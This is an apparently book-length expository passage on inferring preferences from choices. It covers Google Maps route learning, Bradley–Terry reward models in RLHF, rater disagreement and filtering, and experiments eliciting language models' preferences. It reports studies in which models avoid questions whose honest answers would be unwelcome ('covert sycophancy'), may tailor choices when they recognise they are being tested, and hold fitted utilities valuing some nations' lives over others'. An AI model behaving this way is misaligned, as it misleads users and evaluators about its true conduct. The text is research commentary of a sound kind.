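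Kim and colleagues also compared inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less tended to report more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 after controlling for game scores, and chance could explain it. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), but this measure agreed poorly between training runs. It is too early to treat inferred foresight as a reliable personal trait.

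Other recent work concerns perception. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Banerjee and co-authors that infers biases in people's attention from their behaviour, and another by Wang and co-authors that models pedestrians as planning sensibly from an imprecise view of the traffic. These explanations matter because a pedestrian who steps in front of a car she hasn't noticed is not showing that she likes risk.

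### Google Maps and the gate in Nottingham

Most of these trials involve simple grids or games. The Google Maps application that Rawat and Rust describe is much larger and used real trips. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward for travelling along each stretch of road. The software then recommends the route with the highest total reward. They compared this approach with an existing method that chose the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

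Route quality, meaning how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took, reportedly improved by 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The match rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for cars worldwide, and from about 45 to 56 per cent for two-wheelers in a group of test cities. This is a substantial improvement in prediction, but it does not measure whether travellers were happier with their routes.

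It also does not show that the inferred rewards are the travellers' own. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. The drivers presumably did not value the gate itself, and the reward improved the predictions by compensating for the error in the map.

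Travellers' beliefs could distort the rewards in a similar way. If few people know about a pleasant back road, few will use it, and the algorithm may infer that they dislike it. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some may have taken a route because the app suggested it, like employees who stay with a default pension. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

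The predictions also do little to show how travellers plan. In the test cities, the researchers compared three assumptions: that travellers judge each turn by the best route that follows it, by all the routes that follow it, or by all the possibilities for the next ten steps and only the best route after that. With rewards fitted separately for each assumption, the software matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of car trips, so the three are about equally useful for choosing a route.

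An inferred reward that corrects for an error in the map, rather than reflecting what travellers want, could produce bad routes once the map was fixed. If Google corrected the map in Nottingham but kept the inferred rewards, the software would still favour the gated road and might send drivers out of their way to use it.

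## Comparison data used to train language models

Google's routing software learned from trips people were making anyway. Developers of *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually collect judgements specifically for training. They show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

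### From choices to a reward

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This is the softmax rule for two options with the sensitivity fixed at 1. Developers fit the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the sum of ln P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. If raters have compared only A and B, and 60 per cent chose A, the best-fitting reward for A is higher than the reward for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

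The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes choices in this model as a "noisy reflection" of each item's strength. The model assigns each answer one strength for all raters, so it treats disagreement as noise around a single shared ranking. But pooled choices don't show that any rater wavered. If A is chosen 60% of the time, six raters in ten might always choose it and the other four never.

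*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an influential early paper on learning from comparisons, included a 10 per cent chance that a rater chooses at random. This makes the model of each rater more realistic, but the model still uses a single ranking for all raters.

### How a second choice can come first

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and every pair is compared equally often. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so training would favour B even though most raters prefer A to both other answers.

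| Comparison | What raters choose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards can match all three percentages. The fitting step instead makes each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, because the slope of the fitting objective with respect to an answer's reward is its actual wins minus its predicted wins, and the slope is zero at the best fit. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins (40 + 100)/2 = 70 per cent, and C wins 20 per cent. An answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins in the formula, so B must have the highest reward.

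Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any number of answers. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of winning, as does a voting rule called the *Borda count*. They point out that raters can gain by lying under this rule. If just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would win less than 60 per cent of its comparisons and A would come first.

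The ranking also depends on decisions unrelated to anyone's preferences. If C, which nobody ranks first, were left out, A would beat B. A would also come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs. Developers often have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A then wins every comparison with B and C, and the fitted model does not reflect the 40 per cent who ranked A last.

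B may be the right winner. If A's supporters like B almost as much and the others strongly dislike A, a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer should probably give B. If A's supporters dislike B and the others would be nearly as happy with A, it should give A. The raters would make the same choices in both situations, so their choices can't show which situation applies.

### Hidden context and a partial remedy

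Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive as input. It can include the rater's identity, the day, or the instructions she was following. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

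If 20 per cent of the students are poor, and reading about the grant gives each of them a benefit of 10 units and each of the others a loss of 1 unit, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. Yet 80 per cent of raters choose the answer without the grant, so its fitted reward is about 1.4 higher. If the benefit to each poor student were only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and the raters would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover which answer is better on average. The Bradley–Terry ranking does match the averages if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, but that condition fails here because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

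Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A wide range is a warning that the answer's value depends on something the data leave out.

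To test this, the researchers used a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data given to the model did not include which instructions applied to which comparison. Fitted to both kinds of judgement together, the model attributed 53 per cent of the variation in value to the answers themselves, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that something affecting the judgements was missing from the model.

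They then gave several reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Only one answer in each pair was safe.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
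| Distributional, both, ranked by average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by low-end value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement in the last row appeared only when the researchers ranked each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, a cautious rule that in effect lets either group of raters veto an answer. When they ranked answers by average value, the distributional model did worse than the standard one.

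A cautious rule that judges each answer by its worst case suits jailbreaks, but it may not help the poor students. Its choice depends on which answer counts as zero for everyone, and comparisons can't show which one should. If leaving out the grant counts as zero, mentioning it is worth −1 in the worst case, and the rule leaves it out. If mentioning the grant counts as zero, leaving it out is worth −10 in the worst case, and the rule includes it.

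### What raters disagree about

How much this matters depends on whether raters really want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Apart from cases where everyone was close to neutral, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

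| Likely source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request had more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer was | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot claimed it could do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refused and the other complied | 5% | 4% |
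| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Even in the last row, the mistakes are the chatbot's, and raters may have noticed them but differed in how much they cared. This is good evidence against treating every minority vote as a rater's error. The exact shares are less reliable, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers rather than asking the raters. For example, two answers can differ in length even if no rater chose between them for that reason.

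Scores from standard reward models did not identify the pairs of responses that strongly divided annotators. Given one such pair and one that was not strongly divided, the scores picked out the divided pair between 40 and 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training the models on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's did not help. Distributional models developed in the same study did better, at 58 to 65 per cent, but most of the problem remained unsolved.

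The PRISM dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), records who the raters are. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened each conversation with a request of their own, saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". People liked different models. This could be partly because they tended to raise different topics, but differences remained when they had asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

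The models' ranking changed with the raters. One fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people were also very noisy. The finding that no model was the favourite of a majority is more reliable. In the representative American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite among the four shown. When the researchers let 100 white Americans choose a model for everybody, the average rating across the population went up, but non-white participants were worse off than when 100 representative people chose.

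Presentation affected the ratings too. Longer answers and answers with numbered lists scored higher, while refusals and answers with extra line breaks scored lower. Together, such features explained only 6 per cent of the variation. The form of the question can also matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from people's ratings differ significantly from those inferred from their rankings of the same answers.

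### Raters who disagree with themselves

Recording who the rater is doesn't help if the same rater answers differently a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

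On average, 6 to 20 per cent of answers, depending on the pair, went against the participant's own usual choice. Tossing a coin each time would give roughly 35 per cent, so most people had fairly stable views. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients almost equally, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to answer.

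Keswani and colleagues argue from these patterns that the changes are not just random noise. That inference seems hasty, because random utility models also predict more changes when two options are close. For the least stable participants, a model fitted to one session usually became less accurate over time. This is better evidence of real change, because noise around a fixed preference would make predictions equally poor the next day and the next week.

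About half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and it is still unclear why. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their preferences. Or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers more reliable. The researchers say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, however many sessions they run.

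Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings do not express a preference at all. They found that one person in the PRISM dataset had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and had formed a view on the spot in another 14, for instance when a neutral answer about a celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive.

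The researchers picked these cases because the ratings differed, so they do not show how often raters lack opinions. The slider may also exaggerate the problem, because participants rated each answer beside up to three others, and the same greeting could deserve a lower rating beside better answers.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, people's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The rater may have reacted to the wording, as the researchers believe, or taken the second request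 for an engineering question.

### What filtering removes

Purely random mistakes in the ratings do less harm than one might expect. If half of all the choices between A, B and C were coin tosses, B's share of wins would fall from 70 to 60 per cent, A's would fall from 60 to 55, and C's would rise from 20 to 35, so the order would stay the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with half of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 76 and 63 per cent on two benchmarks where guessing scores 50. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and keeping even the choices that raters had made with little confidence worked better than dropping them.

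Removing a group of raters can reverse the order. The 40 per cent agree with the majority's ranking of A, B, C on only one pair in three. Someone pressing buttons at random would agree on about half, so a filter based on agreement with the majority would score the random rater as more reliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and raters' reliability together, describes an earlier model that mixes one set of rewards with its exact reverse. In such a model, a rater who confused the two buttons looks the same as one who wants the opposite of what most people want.

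Some filters assume what raters ought to want. *CleanRM* (2026), which uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a large noisy set, gives the example of raters who depart from the "true preference" because they value emotional validation. But wanting comfort rather than advice is a preference, and a trusted label that differs records what somebody else wanted. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) acknowledges that what counts as a wrong label is ambiguous when the judgement is subjective, but it also tries to reduce the influence of such labels.

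*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a label if existing reward models agree with it and flips it if they do not. Human judges agreed with 69 to 72 per cent of the labels it kept, and with the new label in 57 to 61 per cent of the pairs it flipped. The paper presents this as proof that the filter finds labels that contradict human judgement. On average it did, but the judges sided with the original rater on about four in ten flipped pairs. Many of the flipped pairs may have been ones on which people disagree, and flipping the label then records a dissenting rater as agreeing with the majority.

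Filtering by consistency seems fairer because it compares people only with themselves, but it may favour people with strict views. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Raters with above-average consistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Perhaps careful people notice more dangers, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

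Other recent methods keep the disagreement and try to model it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses noise filtering to build a reward model for a minority group. It discards the group's choices that a general model already predicts and trains on the ones that model gets wrong. This preserves what is distinctive about the group, but it also increases the share of mistaken choices in the training data, because a general model usually fails to predict those too.

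*PEBS* (2026) corrects for raters who use a 0–100 scale differently, since one person's 60 may be another's 80. It notes that pooling their scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person. The correction improved results with some language models and worsened them with others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers changes within one rater, which working conditions may cause. If all raters are tired by the end of a shift, they could all err in the same direction, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not cancel out those errors.

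### Telling an error from a value

Discarding an unusual rating removes an error if the rater would retract it after reading both answers properly and understanding the question. But if she would stand by it, discarding it removes evidence of what she values. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the rating alone, so they need to collect more information.

| Why the rating is unusual | What would reveal it | What to do with it |
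|---|---|---|
| She pressed the wrong button | She chooses the other answer when the pair comes up again | Correct it |
| She missed a false statement | She changes her mind when someone points it out | Correct it |
| She has no opinion | Her answers vary, and she picks "no preference" if she can | Give it little weight |
| The layout or wording swayed her | Her choice changes when the answers swap places or the wording changes | Ask again, with the order balanced |
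| She took "helpful" to mean something else | She is consistent, but changes her mind when the instructions define the word | Clarify the instructions |
| She wants something different | She makes the same choice after all of these checks | Keep it, with a record of who gave it |

Repeating the question does not reveal errors that a rater makes every time. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will be perfectly consistent. So will someone who believes the same false claim every time she reads it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) therefore aims at the judgement a rater would reach after taking in all the relevant information. It defines this judgement by the standard that the people who commissioned the ratings want her to apply. This makes sense for checking facts, but if her values differ from theirs, it could count the difference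 as an error by definition.

Discussion can reveal oversights. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement evidently did not come from deep differences in values. However, they were colleagues with a shared goal, and some may have yielded to a persuasive argument. Raters who revise their answers for an employer may also be trying to please, as some participants probably were when they changed their gambles to fit an absurd rule.

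Asking raters for their reasons would help with cases that repeating the comparison cannot resolve. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking alone can't separate values from impulses, social pressure and passing fads. If a rater writes "the long answer repeats itself", others can check that reason against the text. If she writes "I wanted sympathy, not a list", developers learn which value they would lose by deleting her vote. People's explanations are not always accurate, but developers can test them, for example by offering a short answer that is sympathetic and a long one that is not.

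Few datasets allow these checks. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used ones rarely include two ratings of the same answer by the same person. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most; Zhang and colleagues later published the individual votes. Checking every rating would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small subset of questions would be informative.

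## Preference tests on language models

Repeating a question is much easier with a language model than with a person, because the model can answer it in a thousand separate conversations, each with no record of the others. Researchers can also swap the order of two options or change one word and see how the answers change. They usually say that a model prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, a definition that leaves open whether the model has any experiences.

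### Asking about imaginary outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B", and the model's choice had no consequences. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a random utility model to the answers.

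One set of utilities fitted a language model's choices across many pairs of options, and the fit was better in larger models. A good fit on a single pair would mean little, because a language model already picks each word by a softmax rule, so some pair of utilities will always match how often it answers "A". In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

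These are stated preferences, and people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of models. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low, and a panel of other models judged the two without knowing which was which.

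The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, because when they were told how important it was to perform well, they wrote a version that won 77 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence against assuming that a model's ranking of outcomes will affect everything else it does. Outcomes can still matter, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

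### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks, and each model had to start on the one it chose. The study cost about $800 in model use and had three designs.

| Options | Choices per model | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| A list of items to work through, or one twice as long | 900 | Completed the list |
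| Two questions of different types, mostly from the website Quora | 900 | Answered the question |
| Two work tasks from different industries | 720 | Began the task |

The researchers cut off the work tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but did not tell the models about this limit before they chose.

In the first design, three kinds of list contained tedious tasks: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three asked for crossword clues, metaphors or joke meanings for acronyms. When the amount of text required was the same, models usually chose the shorter list more often for the tedious tasks than for the others. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. It was stronger in models that scored higher on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and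 0.58 among the nine that never do, though chance could explain the second figure.

The two groups of tasks differ in the risk of error as well as in tedium. A metaphor has no correct answer, but a sorted list can be wrong, and a longer list gives more chances for a mistake. A model trained to avoid errors might therefore choose the shorter list whether or not the work is tedious. Adding a task that is dull but impossible to get wrong would help separate these explanations.

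The second design included 20 "leisure" questions. To create these, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then used another model to invent questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model chose the leisure questions more often than any other type. Of the real questions, models favoured those that asked them to explain a concept or fix a problem, and all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. In the third design, models tended to choose professional and scientific work over real estate, but they agreed with each other less about work tasks than about questions.

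To find out what made a question attractive, the researchers had the models rate questions on 15 features. One was how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. With the other features held constant, the models would choose a question rated low on this feature over one rated high about six times in seven. They tended to favour questions from people in distress, so they were not simply avoiding emotional subjects.

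Wang and colleagues call this pattern covert sycophancy, and suggest that training models to please people has taught them to avoid awkward truths instead of flattering users openly. But the experiment shows that models avoid an awkward question when they can choose an easier one, and ordinary users rarely offer that choice. A model might still answer the awkward question honestly if it were the only one.

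### How much the order matters

The models' choices also depended on which option came first. To separate this from the tasks themselves, the researchers added a term α to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln [P(first) / P(second)] = r(first) − r(second) + α.

Because the order was random, each task was equally likely to come first or second. A general tendency to choose the first option therefore raises α, not the score of any task. The researchers report all these numbers on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Here are the values of α for five of the models, where a positive value means a bias towards the first option.

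| Model | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 483 | 964 |
| Mistral Large | −244 | 716 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| GPT 5.4 | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | 16 |

Llama's order effect of 964 points means that it would choose the first of two equally good work tasks 257 times for every time it chose the second. Mistral Large favoured whichever question came second but whichever work task came first, so researchers can't use a single measurement to correct for a model's order effect in every kind of choice. The effect was generally smaller in models that reason before answering.

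Order effects complicate the finding that more capable models have more consistent preferences. The task scores exclude α, but Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices. If a model always takes the first option and the order is random, each of the three pairwise choices among x, y and z is in effect a coin toss. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a quarter of triples would be cyclic even though the model follows a simple rule.

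For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models with the strongest order effects. For the work tasks, leaving out such models weakened it to −0.25, which chance could easily explain. The researchers prefer to keep every model because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from order effects or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable if the concern is that somebody could exploit the model. Keeping every model gives less convincing evidence that capable models have more settled preferences between tasks, and for that purpose only the result on questions holds up reasonably well.

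Even there, a model could show fewer cycles because its utilities are further apart or because its choices are less noisy. As with the woman's lunches, choice frequencies give only the product of the utility gap and the sensitivity.

### Whether order effects express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are compatible with meaningful preferences. In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" whether A was $3,000 and B was a car or the reverse. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They conclude that always choosing "A" is how the model expresses indifference in a forced choice. They also found that utilities fitted the choices much better after they averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

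A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log odds of choosing "A", and the model favours $3,000 over the car by 0.5. It would then choose "A" 92 per cent of the time when the money came first and 82 per cent when the car did. If the sum were $10,000 and the model favoured it by 4, it would choose the money at least 88 per cent of the time in either position. Averaging over the two orders would also improve the fit here, because it mostly cancels the bias. The evidence therefore supports averaging, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent whenever its choice depends on the order. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would test indifference more directly.

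If the order of the options decides most of Llama's choices between work tasks because Llama is indifferent, then it has almost no preferences between those tasks to measure.

### Wording and awareness of being tested

A model's answers might also depend on how the researcher phrases the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, replacing "A" and "B" with other labels, and placing the questions inside long records of programming work. The rankings remained very similar. This is good evidence against the concern for the two models they report, GPT-4o and its smaller version, though closely ranked outcomes can change places without altering a long ranking much. Wang and colleagues used only English, with one standard prompt for each kind of choice.

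Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then choose what they expect an evaluator to approve of. Wang and colleagues reply that most of the choices had no obvious right answer, and that the choices had real consequences because the models had to do the work they chose.

The first reply borrows from economics, where experimenters pay participants according to their choices so that a careless answer costs them money. This works because people want money. Having to sort 160 words gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it already has a preference between the tasks, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. The requirement does ensure that the researchers observe a choice the model acts on.

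The second reply is better, and the results give it some support. A model trying to impress an evaluator might well avoid harmful questions and choose the ones where it could help most, as these models did. It would have less reason to avoid tedious work or to prefer abstract reflection to solving someone's problem.

### Asking for beliefs as well as decisions

When Laidlaw and Russell inferred a doctor's priorities from her treatment decisions, they had to assume that she knew each patient's true risk. Researchers can ask a language model for its estimate of the risk in one conversation and its decision in another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), with four models and four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

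The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If p is its reported probability of illness, the expected costs are

- c_FP(1 − p) for diagnosing it, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm
- c_FN p for ruling it out, where c_FN is the cost of a missed illness
- c_defer for deferring.

The researchers assumed the model's decisions followed the softmax rule and found the costs that made those decisions most probable. Under this rule, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

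The model's reported probability helps to distinguish excessive caution from an overestimate of the risk. Suppose a model can't defer and diagnoses illness whenever the true risk is above 20 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, but only 1.5 times as bad if it estimates the risk at 40 per cent when the true risk is 20 per cent.

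Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use. The table gives the share of decisions that match the lowest-cost option under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
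| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero easily predicts this, but it reveals little about the other two costs.

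Telling models which costs to use usually moved the fitted ratios towards the target, but for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning it moved them the wrong way in a quarter of settings.

### What a reported belief leaves open

The probability a model reports may not be the one that guides its decision. When the researchers added random errors of about 10 per cent to the reported probabilities, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 per cent. Averaging five reports changed it by less than 2 per cent. These checks only address random error, so a model that always reported 20 per cent but decided as if the risk were 40 per cent would pass both, and the researchers would overestimate its concern about missed illness.

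Knowing the model's beliefs does not remove the planner-reward problem either, because an anti-rational model with the opposite preferences would report the same probabilities and make the same decisions. The researchers rule this out by assuming that the model tends to choose what it prefers.

The fitted costs also changed when the prompt included a probability, even the model's own estimate from another conversation. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Information about the patient should change only a model's beliefs, so the method had not fully separated beliefs from costs. To measure the problem, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much supplying accurate probabilities would improve decisions if the costs stayed fixed. Their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they used the costs fitted after the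 change, though they had fitted those costs to the same decisions they were predicting.

The prompt's wording may explain part of this shift. The prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision about the patient, and the researchers counted "no" as deferring. A model might answer "no" because the description contained too little information, and "yes" once the prompt included a probability, even if the way it weighs deferral against error stayed the same.

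### Where the dispositions come from

Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences they found as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies reward models for doing tedious work, for instance, and have no obvious reason to discourage questions about real estate. But the researchers could not test the models before the later stages of training, so they can't say which stage produced a preference. The questions behind the leisure result came from text that models tend to produce when left alone, so choosing them could be another sign of the same tendency.

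Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which their own gain could conflict with other players' gains, equality or the environment. They estimated the weight a model gave to each of these concerns, along with faults such as short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. The estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. Estimates from 15 standard preference tests, adapted for language models, did not consistently predict choices in the games. This may be because most such tests isolate a single concern, while the games involve trade-offs between several.

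The researchers also told the models to adopt one of 24 personas with different priorities, and the weights inferred for the models broadly followed the instructions. So even a preference that stays the same when the wording, order and game change may belong to the role a model is playing, and a few lines of text can change that role.
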